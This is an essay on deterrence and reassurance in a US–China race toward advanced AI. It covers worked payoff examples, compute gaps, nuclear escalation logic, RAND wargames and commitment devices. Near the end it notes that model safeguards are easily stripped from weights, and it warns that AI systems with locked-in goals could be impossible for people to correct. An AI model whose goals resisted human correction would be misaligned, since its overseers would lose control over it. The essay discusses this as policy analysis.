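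AI makes it easy to probe how a rival will respond. An attacker can make a cyber intrusion as small as it likes and deny responsibility. When a company's AI agents enter a foreign system by accident, the company's home government can observe the reaction without having ordered anything. The target state could reveal less by responding to all such accidents in the same way, but it would first have to tell them apart from deliberate attacks.

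### A leading state protecting its data centres

Suppose D now leads in AI, and C is considering an attack on D's data centres. A vague threat should deter a missile strike fairly well, because governments usually respond to attacks on their own territory. C might put the chance of a response at 0.8, and with the original payoffs it would expect to lose 20 by attacking. D doesn't need to say how it would respond, since a vague threat preserves the advantage D already has.

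The best argument for ambiguity is that both kinds of clear promise have drawbacks. A promise to retaliate only for missile strikes could invite cyberattacks, while a promise to retaliate for every attack could oblige D to punish an accident and give AI companies less reason to defend themselves. If ambiguity leads attackers to plan for retaliation and companies to plan without it, it protects D better than a clear promise would.

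The argument against ambiguity is strongest for cyberattacks. If D can identify C only 70% of the time, as in the earlier example of attribution, the chance of a response falls to 0.56 and C expects to gain 4. The cheap limited response from earlier doesn't solve this problem. Even if D used it every time it identified C, C would expect to gain

0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 10 = 11.

The response would again have to leave C about 26 worse off. C could also probe with minor intrusions, and each one D ignored would be evidence that D might ignore the next.

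Better attribution and consistent responses to small intrusions would help more here than clearer or vaguer wording. Neither would do much to deter C if it expected D's project to make D dominant. With that much at stake, C would attack unless a response looked nearly certain.

### A trailing state threatening the leader's project

The roles now switch. D is behind, C is racing to superintelligence, and D is vague about whether it would interfere. If C values success at 960 and puts the chance of effective interference at 0.4, with a loss of 40, its expected gain from continuing is

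0.6 × 960 − 0.4 × 40 = 560.

D may be more resolved than C because it fears for its survival. But even if the chance rose to 0.7, C would still expect to gain 260. At a chance of 0.4, D would have to threaten a loss of more than 1,440 to deter C. A 5% risk of shared escalation would deter C only if C lost more than 11,200 in the escalation, which on this scale could mean nuclear war.

Ambiguity is more likely to deter individual decisions within the race than the race as a whole. Suppose that letting AI systems conduct research without supervision is worth only 20 more to C than a slower, supervised approach. If C fears the full loss of 40, a 40% chance of interference is enough to make it choose the slower approach. Companies make many of these decisions, and they may have less to gain from speed than a government that wants dominance.

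Staying vague also keeps C from learning what to repair if D's sabotage tools are good, or that it is safe if they are poor. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* finds that whether such ambiguity can last depends partly on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is, so a leader with good spies would be harder to keep uncertain. An open threat might also provoke C, since, as Trager points out, states that come to see another as hostile may even strike first.

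Ambiguity can fail because C may never learn what D wants it to avoid. Each new model looks much like the last, and C can reasonably take D's silence as permission. Meanwhile, D grows more afraid and can't wait for proof. In Patell and Guest's model, the trailing state has to decide whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive advantage. If D hasn't given a clear warning by then, it may attack a project that C would have been willing to slow down.

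D could avoid this by telling C privately which developments it fears most, without revealing how it would stop them. The warning would be somewhat credible even without a costly signal, because neither side wants a war over a line that C didn't know existed. C would also learn how close to the line it could safely go, so the development D names would have to come early enough to leave D time to act.

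## Deterring a rival that has more compute

A warning from D about a particular development still has to give C a reason to avoid it. This is harder if C has much more compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) than D, because C may expect to gain more by continuing. At present, C is the United States and D is China.

### The compute gap and the model gap

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had data on, and China about 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Epoch counted chips by location, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

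The supply of new chips is even more lopsided. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China also gets chips from other Chinese firms, licensed imports and smuggling, so its total supply is larger than Huawei's output.

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall, but some of the open-weight models were American.

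The lag also depends on the task. According to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, security researchers said a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu could match the latest American models at finding security bugs but was behind in other tasks. Outsiders also see only what companies release. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China also has models that aren't public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

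### Why the lag is short, and what the extra compute buys

A large compute gap can produce a short lag because the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling. Suppose C has five times as much compute as D, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose also that both countries' largest training runs grow fourfold each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. These rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates for recent years. Each country's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and D reaches C's current position after t years, where

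12^t = 5, so t ≈ 0.65, or about eight months.

The same gap would mean a longer lag if progress slowed. If training runs stopped growing and only methods improved, D would need about 18 months.

D can also save compute by copying. It knows from C's results which approaches work, and it can train its own models on the outputs of C's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

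So C's extra compute doesn't make its model proportionally better. But it lets C's researchers try more ideas, and this matters because experiments can take more compute than training the resulting model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of the models it released.

Extra compute also lets C run more copies of a model. If both countries had an equally good model for finding software flaws, C could run five copies for every one of D's. Tests that compare one model with another don't measure this advantage. It would matter more if AI systems did most AI research, because C would then have five times as many automated researchers, and D's lag might start to grow.

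A lead in models or copies doesn't quickly become military power, though. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little to armed forces that need years to absorb AI. CNAS adds that AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Governments may therefore overestimate what the leader stands to gain, but a threat has to outweigh the gain the leader expects, even if that expectation is too high.

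### How a lead weakens a threat

In the original worked example, D deters C if C puts the chance of a response above 0.6. If C's lead raises its gain from 60 to 90, the threshold becomes

90 / (90 + 40) ≈ 0.69.

Believing that D was 65% likely to respond would have deterred C before, but wouldn't now. The lead might also reduce C's loss, for example by helping C repair its networks before D can attack them.

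| Situation | C's gain | C's loss if D responds | Chance of a response needed to deter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| C's lead makes the prize bigger | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| The lead also protects C | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| D finds a way to do more damage | 90 | 60 | 0.60 |

These changes apply to acts where the lead is useful, such as racing to superintelligence or coercing others with AI. They matter less for a threat over something that C's compute doesn't help it get. The last row also shows that D can offset a bigger prize without matching C's compute, if D has some other way to hurt C.

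### From a wrestling match to an auction

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme way to deter a rival that has more compute. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, probably won't let its owner conquer a nuclear-armed state.

Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size and quality of its forces, and therefore on its economy and allies. Fearon compares that kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so Fearon compares a serious conflict between two nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, or even limited nuclear damage, and the weaker side can win if it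 will accept more than the stronger one.

Suppose a nuclear war would cost each side 1,000. If D yields, C gains 90 and D loses 100. If C backs down, both get nothing. C will accept a risk of war, p, as long as

(1 − p) × 90 > p × 1,000,

which means up to about 8.3%. D will accept up to 10%, because a greater risk would cost it more than yielding. If D can raise the risk to 9%, C should back down. The amount of compute on each side doesn't appear in this calculation. C's lead affects it only through the prize. When the prize was 60, C would have accepted a risk of about 5.7%.

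As in the earlier examples, C can't observe how much D would lose by yielding. An unresolved D that would lose only 30 won't accept more than a 3% risk. C therefore has a reason to keep bidding until it finds out which type it faces, which is dangerous.

The auction becomes even more dangerous if both sides think the outcome will decide their future. If C stood to gain 960 and D stood to lose 900, C would accept a risk of war of up to 49% and D up to 90%. D would still outbid C, but only after the two had raised the risk of war to about 50%.

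Fearon's main example of the weaker side succeeding is North Korea. Its population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. But Fearon acknowledges that North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, and it went without an invasion for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. So the case is good evidence that a much weaker state can protect itself, but not that nuclear weapons were the only reason.

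D can also protect itself from invasion more easily than it can stop C's AI project. C might believe that D would risk nuclear war to save its capital, but doubt that D would do so over a training run. Fearon's argument also implies that both states have less reason to risk a war over the race if D can still retaliate after C builds AGI, because winning is then worth less to C and D loses less by letting C win.

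### Whether AI could end nuclear retaliation

The opposing view is that AI could let C destroy or disable D's nuclear forces. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, submarines and mobile missiles survive mainly because enemies can't find them, but a sufficiently advanced AI system could. It would combine data from many sensors and pick out faint traces, such as disturbances in a submarine's wake. If this worked, D could no longer count on having any nuclear weapons left after an attack.

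Fearon replies that C would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and couldn't test the whole plan in advance. Suppose D has 200 launchers, and C has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, C's chance of destroying all of them is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

Even with a 99.9% success rate for each launcher, there would be almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survived.

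But failures might not be independent. A cyberattack on D's command system could disable every launcher at once. Fearon thinks D could make this much harder by isolating the system from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary. In that case, C would have to attack physically or overthrow D's government before D recovered. If C had a near-perfect missile defence, D could use other means of delivery, such as smuggling small weapons into C's territory or releasing underwater drones near its ports.

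The Modern War Institute essay also predicts that AI will help the side that is hiding. D could use it to create convincing decoys or feed false images into C's satellite data. Any decisive advantage might therefore be brief and hard to recognise. According to the essay, this uncertainty could discourage a first strike but also encourage an arms race.

Fearon has the better of the argument about a perfect first strike, but C wouldn't need perfection to gain in an auction. Suppose better missile defence and targeting cut C's expected loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 600. C would then accept a risk of up to

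90 / (90 + 600) ≈ 13%,

which is more than D's 10%. D now has to give way, although it can still do terrible damage. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stayed as they were. He expects the threatened state to respond, and warns that its efforts could be costly and dangerous. So his conclusion depends partly on whether D can adapt its forces as quickly as C improves its AI.

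Even a mistaken belief about what AI can do could be dangerous. Kreps and colleagues, in the introduction to their collection, report Karl Mueller's point that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do, whatever it can really do. If D sees a one-in-ten chance that C's project will end D's ability to retaliate, and would lose 1,000 if that happened, letting the project continue carries an expected loss of 100. D's leaders might run serious risks to avoid that, even if Fearon is right and the chance is close to zero.

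C can make such fears worse by boasting. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to avoid sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because those claims could intensify nuclear competition with China and Russia. D can't safely assume that an exaggerated claim is a bluff, even if C sees it as an easy way to discourage D.

### Costs that weigh more on the weaker side

D still has to convince C of its resolve, and having little compute can make that easier. Suppose C has 75 units of compute and D has 15, and each sets aside five for emergencies. C gives up a fifteenth of its compute and may hardly notice, so the act would prove very little about its resolve. D gives up a third. In the earlier example, an unresolved D would lose only 30 by yielding, so it wouldn't set the compute aside if doing so meant losing more than that.

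Poor states don't necessarily send better signals, since C could give up as much by setting aside more chips. A signal's effect depends on whether the rival understands how much the sender has given up.

Sacrificing compute can also defeat its own purpose. While D's five units sit idle, C's usable advantage grows from 5:1 to 7.5:1 if C keeps all its own chips running. D would show resolve but might also increase the gain it wants C to forgo. D would do better to accept costs that don't slow its AI research, or that prepare it for a confrontation, such as spending on backup power and spare network equipment.

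### Strong models from fewer chips

D can reduce C's expected gain by showing that C's lead is smaller than C thought. If a strong Chinese model lowers the prize in the example from 90 back to 60, the threshold falls from 0.69 back to 0.6. DeepSeek's R1 model probably had some such effect, given how much it surprised American officials.

Such a display can be convincing because users can test the model themselves, but the claim that it took little compute is harder to check. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips to train V3, the model on which it built R1, but that doesn't include earlier experiments. A company might also have used hidden chips or trained its model on a rival's outputs. If D trained on C's outputs, the display shows that D can follow C closely, but not that D could overtake C, or keep up if C stopped the copying.

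A strong model is also weak evidence of a government's resolve, since companies release models to attract customers. It can be evidence of capability if it is good at something D could use to retaliate. Zhipu's reported success at finding security bugs is relevant because someone who finds a bug can exploit it as well as fix it.

China may already be able to do serious damage without any new model. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* argues that China outpaces the United States in some areas, including offensive cyber operations, and cites a Dutch military intelligence judgement that the two are evenly matched. Offensive cyber operations are secret, so outsiders can't verify these rankings. But if they are roughly right, China's share of the world's AI chips is a poor guide to how much it could hurt the United States.

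Displays of capability can backfire by persuading C to tighten its export controls. In April 2025 a US congressional committee responded to DeepSeek's success by recommending stronger controls, and the same month the government stopped sales of the H20 chip. The timing doesn't prove that DeepSeek caused the halt in sales. Others concluded that the controls had failed and mainly hurt American companies. After the Zhipu release, OODA Loop expected pressure on the White House as it revised its AI policy, but that pressure could lead to tighter or looser controls.

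D therefore can't be sure how C will respond to a strong model. If C had been confident of a long lead, it may give up hope of dominance. But it may also conclude that it has only a few months left to secure its lead, and take more risks to do so. D could try to prevent the second reaction by combining the display with an assurance, such as an offer to accept the same limits it wants C to accept.

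### Pressure on supply chains

D can also threaten to cut off materials and equipment that C needs. This threat is more effective because C is building many data centres and so would lose more if supplies ran short. China has already shown, through its rare-earth licences, that it can disrupt foreign industry.

The most severe version would involve Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. American controls already keep the best of these chips from China, so a halt in production would hurt American AI companies more. But Chinese manufacturers also use many Taiwanese chips, and a blockade could start the war that D hopes to avoid. By threatening a blockade, D would show that it would accept great harm to its own economy, but C might doubt the threat because of that harm.

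Milder pressure loses force as customers find other suppliers. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. C may also answer a restriction on minerals with one on chips, which would leave D further behind. This pressure works best if C can't replace the supplies before the critical stage of the race and D says clearly what C must do to get them back.

### Nuclear risk

D could raise the risk of nuclear war by putting its nuclear forces on alert or moving them closer to use. This would be a convincing sign that D saw the dispute as vital, because D would face the same danger as C. Such a move would be especially striking from China, which has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A nuclear threat over AI would conflict with that policy, so Washington might doubt the threat or decide that the policy no longer meant much.

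If D fears an attack on its command system, it could also automate its retaliation, so that C can't prevent it by killing or isolating D's leaders. The Modern War Institute essay notes that Russia has reportedly kept a semi-automatic Soviet system for launching a nuclear response if its leaders are cut off. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command and control. But any automated system could respond to a false alarm, and AI could make false alarms more likely by feeding deceptive data to the system's sensors.

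Nuclear signals and defences against nuclear attack also tend to provoke new weapons. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, an underwater nuclear drone designed to avoid it. C might respond to D's alerts or new missiles with better defences, which would make D worry again about its ability to retaliate. D has the most reason to accept these dangers when its survival is at stake, and little reason to accept them over the release of a somewhat better model.

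### States with little compute of their own

Most countries have no frontier AI companies and few advanced chips. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two options for middle powers in this position: aligning with the United States or China, or coordinating with each other. A country that chooses alignment could offer American or Chinese companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to their best systems.

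Alignment might also bring protection, but the protector would decide whether to respond to an attack, and could threaten to withdraw access in a later dispute. Coordination would leave the members freer and could combine several weak threats into a strong one. Suppose each of ten countries could make C lose 5 by closing its market to C's companies. With a gain of 60, C would ignore a threat from any one of them unless it was more than 92% sure of a response. If all ten acted together, C's loss would be 50 and the threshold would fall to about 55%. But each country would prefer the other nine to bear the cost, and C could offer some of them a better deal for staying out.

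A few countries have stronger means of pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could hurt either superpower's AI industry despite having little compute itself. But it has mostly used this position in cooperation with Washington rather than to deter it.

### How American players responded

RAND's crisis exercises, such as Robot Insurgency, give some idea of how American officials might react to a rival's progress. Girven, writing for the team that runs them, reports 52 runs across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours.

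RAND ran the Two Moonshots game six times and reported the results in October 2025. In the first turn, American intelligence learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

According to Smith and colleagues, the players' advice depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first. Those who expected AGI to give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about losing to China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who prioritized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding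 with China.

In the example's terms, the players disagreed mainly about the size of g, so the same Chinese programme led them to opposite recommendations. This makes it hard for Beijing to predict the effect of its signals. The players also had trouble judging whether either claim about AGI was true, but many wanted to help American companies anyway, with investment, looser energy regulation or access to sensitive government data. An ambitious Chinese announcement could easily cause the acceleration that China wanted to prevent.

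Cyber Surprise, a wargame that RAND reported in March 2026, put the United States behind China in one important field. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of the report, says RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, China had an AI system called LING MAO that could find and repair flaws in software. As China used it, American spies began to lose their longstanding access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit Taiwan, where a typhoon was approaching, and American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications. The evidence pointed to China but wasn't conclusive.

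The players were very willing to escalate, even though they had poor intelligence about LING MAO and didn't know how far comparable American models had got. Many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it".

China's most provocative move at the start of the scenario was a defensive one, fixing its own software. The repairs removed American options, and the players saw a reason to use those options while they still could. This is a warning for a trailing state that hopes to deter by closing the gap. D might avoid some of this danger by improving its defences gradually, or before C comes to depend on their weaknesses.

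The two exercises don't show that falling behind makes a government more aggressive. Cyber Surprise changed who was ahead, but it also added attacks on American companies, which would have made players more aggressive whoever was ahead. The groups were also small, and the players were advising an American president. For a compute-poor state's deterrence, it matters more how Chinese leaders would react to an American lead, and these games can't show that. A better test would give Chinese and American players the same scenario with no attack in it, and vary only which country was ahead.

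## How the leading state can avert a preventive attack

If Chinese leaders saw an American lead the way RAND's players saw LING MAO, they might want to act before they lost the chance. A state makes a preventive attack now because it expects to be weaker later. To avert one, the leading state, C, could promise never to use its lead to dominate the trailing state, D. But D has to choose whether to attack while C is still too weak to break that promise, and once C is strong enough, there may be nothing to stop it from doing so.

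### Why a promise may not prevent a war

D would have this problem even if it knew everything about C's forces and present intentions. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war between two fully informed states.

Powell imagines two states, C and D, dividing a stream of benefits, such as the yearly income from a territory. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys part of the value. If C is growing stronger, it has to offer D at least as much as D could expect from fighting today. C can hand over some of this immediately, but the rest has to come later, when C could get more by fighting. D won't believe any promise that would leave C with less than it could win then. War follows when C's gain in power from one year to the next is larger than the value that fighting would destroy.

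In symbols, let B be the total value of the benefits. C could secure M₀ by fighting this year or M₁ by fighting next year, and D could secure N₀ by fighting this year. A benefit of 1 next year is worth δ today. D fights if

δM₁ − M₀ > B − (M₀ + N₀).

Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so that B is 10. War would destroy a fifth of this and leave 8. Each side has an even chance of winning today, so M₀ and N₀ are both 4. By next year, better AI will raise C's chance to 90%, so M₁ is 7.2. The left side is then 0.9 × 7.2 − 4 = 2.48 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so D fights. Even if C gave D everything this year, D could count on no more than 2.8 from next year onwards. Waiting would be worth at most

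1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52,

which is less than the 4 it expects from war. Both states would rather split the benefits evenly for good, which would be worth 5 to each, but D knows that C wouldn't keep to this.

How fast C's chance rises matters as well as how far. If it rose to 70% next year and 90% the year after, C could give D everything for two years, and waiting would be worth up to about 4.17 to D. That would be enough to avert an attack. One remedy may therefore be for C to slow down, although D would need some way to check that it had.

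For very patient states, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − w) > w, where Δ is the rise in C's chance of winning and w is the share that war destroys. When w is 0.2, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. When w is 0.5, no rise is large enough, which fits Fearon's view that nuclear weapons limit what a lead is worth. But the formula assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. If AI would later give C a 90% chance of winning with almost no damage, D could expect at most a tenth of the benefits by waiting and a quarter by fighting today, so it might fight despite the destruction.

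In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies this reasoning to superintelligence. States normally keep treaties partly because others would punish them for cheating, for example by cutting trade or military cooperation, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties. Delaney thinks that if C could guarantee not to dominate D, D could accept C having superintelligence and might even welcome a share of the wealth it produced.

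The strength of this argument depends on whether such an advantage is possible. Delaney thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain one. One commenter on the essay put the chance below 10%, mainly because a rival's ability to retaliate would be hard to eliminate. Another commenter expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread too gradually to cause alarm.

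### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

A commitment problem gives D a motive to attack, but D still has to decide that attacking is worthwhile. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways C can influence that decision. C can make an attack less likely to succeed, make its consequences worse for D, or make waiting less frightening.

Suppose a rival state, D, sees a 20% chance that the leading state, C, will dominate it, and D would lose 900 if that happened. D's expected loss from waiting is 180. An attack would stop C's project half the time, so it would reduce that expected loss by 90. D would lose 60 by attacking, including losses from any retaliation. Since 60 is less than 90, D attacks.

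| What C does | Chance that an attack works | D's expected loss from waiting | Loss that an attack would avert | Cost of attacking | What D does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 180 | 90 | 60 | Attacks |
| Protects its AI projects | 30% | 180 | 54 | 60 | Holds back |
| Threatens to retaliate | 50% | 180 | 90 | 100 | Holds back |
| Reassures D | 50% | 90 | 45 | 60 | Holds back |
| Does a little of each | 40% | 160 | 64 | 70 | Holds back |

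Protection includes air defences, hidden facilities, stronger buildings and spare capacity. C has to pay for it in advance, and tighter security may slow its research. D can look for whatever C has left unprotected. Protection is least effective against attacks that cost D little. If a cyberattack cost D only 10, even a 6% chance of success would make it worth trying. Mueller also counts striking D's weapons before D can use them as protection, but warns that this could start a major war.

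A threat to retaliate may cost C less, since it already has armed forces. But threatening to damage D's AI projects may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its data centres to destroy better ones. C therefore has to threaten something else that D values. Mueller notes that putting data centres near civilians could make the threat more credible, because an attack would seem more likely to escalate. Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, want data centres to be remote, to limit deaths.

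Reassurance matters because a rival deciding whether to attack compares war with the peace it expects. Mueller cites Japan, which in 1941 started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The leading state could offer its rival joint research, shared technology or more openness about its projects. Such rewards work best when the rival receives them continually and would lose them by attacking. But reputations change slowly, and a rival that already suspects the leading state will notice whatever confirms its suspicion.

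The three approaches can also conflict. If C's new defences made D think the chance of domination was 25%, D's expected loss from waiting would rise to 225. An attack with a 30% chance of success would then avert an expected loss of 67.5, more than the 60 D would lose by attacking, so the defences would not deter it. Sharing technology might calm D but also make it better at attacking. Mueller finds less conflict with spare capacity and better attribution, since neither helps C much to attack D.

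Like Delaney, he notes that China might prefer to copy American advances, which would give it more reason to spy on American laboratories than to destroy them.

### Why costly gestures fail to reassure

Patell and Guest examine reassurance in more detail. They study a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would decide not to threaten its rivals' survival even if it had AI that made this easy. Their game has three steps:

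1. C chooses a signal. It may be restrained or aggressive, and D can't see which.
2. D sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, both sides suffer and the game ends.
3. If D has waited, C gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against D.

Suppose both states would lose 100 if D, the lagging state, attacked C, the leading state. If C dominated D, D would lose 900, and C would gain 500 if it is aggressive but nothing if it is restrained. If D doesn't attack and C leaves it alone, both get zero. D therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 100/900, or about 11%.

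C might try to prove that it is restrained by incurring a sunk cost. A restrained C would give up as much as 100 to win D's trust, because that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive C would give up as much as 600, because D's trust would spare it the loss of 100 and also let it win the 500. An aggressive C would therefore be willing to make any gesture that a restrained C would make, so D learns nothing from it.

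Signalling restraint is the reverse of signalling resolve. In the earlier example, the resolved state had more to lose from a challenge than the unresolved one, so it would give up more to prevent it. When C signals restraint, an untrustworthy C gains more than a trustworthy one if D believes it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because an aggressive C would keep bearing them until it was ready to dominate D.

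Patell and Guest identify two further obstacles. One, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a signal has to remain convincing after C has become far stronger. C's good behaviour while other states could punish it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't. A financial penalty that seems huge today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

The type-shift problem is the danger that C's leaders or their aims will change. In the example, D would attack if it thought there was more than an 11% chance of C becoming aggressive later, even if it knew that C was restrained today. Regular diplomacy can help by giving D fresh evidence about C's aims, but it cannot show how a future government would use a power that nobody has ever had.

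### Commitments that could still bind a dominant state

C needs a commitment that would restrain it even if it were aggressive. One approach is to tie its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it dominates D. In the game, the penalty has to be at least 500. With a penalty of 300, an aggressive C would promise restraint, wait for its advantage, break the promise and still gain 200. With a penalty of 500 or more, both types would make the promise and keep it. D still wouldn't know which type it faced, but it would have no reason to attack.

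Ordinary audience costs probably can't reach that level. American voters might forgive a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States benefited, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it. Patell and Guest think C would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

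A pledge would reveal C's type in one case. An aggressive C might fear that if it left its advantage unused, D would catch up and threaten it. If C thought this was worse than fighting now, and the penalty was at least 600, it would refuse to make the pledge. D would then know that C was aggressive, and would attack.

Another approach is escrow, in which C gives valuable assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. If C got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, which C could leave in another country permanently while continuing to use them over the internet. The host could seize or destroy the chips if C attacked D.

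C might instead try to recover the chips by force. To prevent the host from destroying them, C would have to strike the host and D at the same time, which is harder than striking D alone. The deposit could also become too small to restrain C. For example, C might deposit chips that it values at 500, but value them at only 100 once AI has made chips more plentiful. C could add to the deposit as its economy grew, but D would have to trust C to do so.

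C could also try to make domination impossible, or at least much harder, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. C might build AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities, or that refused to help dominate another country even if C's government told them to. It might build weapons that could fire only after an attack on C. A related idea is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that would cut power to C's military data centres if C struck first.

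| Commitment | What would stop C from dominating D | What D would need to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge or law | Punishment by voters, legislators or other states | That they could still impose a penalty C cared about |
| Escrow | Loss of the assets | That the holder was independent and C had no replacements |
| Automatic penalty | Loss of C's own key systems | That the trigger worked and C had no systems outside it |
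| Weapons that fire only in defence | The weapons' own controls | That C couldn't deceive or remove the controls, and had few ordinary weapons |
| AI that can't or won't help | Missing abilities or reliable refusal | What C's known systems could do, and that it had no secret ones |

Some of these ideas have precedents. Nuclear weapons have locks that prevent unauthorised use, although these restrain individuals rather than the government that owns the weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

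The controls would have to withstand deception by both sides. C might fake an attack on itself to unlock its defensive weapons, while D might hide a real attack so that they stayed locked. An automatic penalty creates a different risk, because D could fake an American first strike to shut down American systems. Simpler rules may be safer. For example, keeping a missile out of D's territory only requires knowing the missile's location, whereas preventing a first strike requires determining who started the war.

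Controls on AI itself are even harder. Developers can't yet reliably make models refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. D would also have to rule out secret projects, perhaps by tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. Even a permitted system might invent something that C could use to dominate D without further help from AI, or help build a successor without the same limits.

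C could try to make every generation of AI pass its limits on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this would be technically difficult and dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a system whose goals they had locked in.

### What the United States could do now

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals need no new technology. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more oversight of weapons that AI helps design.

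Congress could also make it harder for a president to launch a surprise attack, but the wording of the law would matter a great deal. A bill proposed in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. Covert action could be another loophole, because in some circumstances a president can limit notification of it to eight members of Congress.

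None of these steps would restrain a determined president on its own, and D couldn't tell from a published model specification whether a secret military version followed it. The steps could even alarm D, which might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think this risk is probably worth taking, and that several weak measures together may reassure D more than any one alone.

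### How much D needs to believe

The more D fears C to begin with, the more reassurance it needs. If D were sure that C would gain a decisive advantage, C would have to persuade D that the chance of C using it was below 11%. Patell and Guest think this would be very difficult, though perhaps possible with a major political effort and technical breakthroughs.

Real governments are likely to be less certain. Suppose D thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence would make domination possible, a 60% chance that C will build it first and a 50% chance that C would then use it against D. The chance of domination is

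0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15,

which is still above 11%, so D attacks. But C now has to reduce only the last probability, from 50% to about 37%. If D instead agreed with Delaney's commenter that a decisive advantage had less than a 10% chance of following, its estimate of domination would be below 3%, and it would hold back without any reassurance.

D may also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case C's promise would have to last only until D caught up. The danger of nuclear escalation could deter D too. If that danger led D to expect a loss of 300 from attacking, it would hold back as long as it put the chance of domination below a third.

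Patell and Guest contrast their view with that of Hendrycks and Khoja, who say that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good case against relying on promises alone, especially if D expects C to become unbeatable. But their conclusion is too strong when D is less certain, because D then needs only to think that waiting is less dangerous than war, even if it doesn't trust C completely.

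The commitments that would reassure D most would take away some of C's sovereignty, and Patell and Guest say it is far from obvious that the United States should accept that loss. Leaders who thought an attack unlikely would have little reason to accept it, and by the time they took the danger seriously, D might already be deciding whether to strike.

### Restraint and resilience without MAIM

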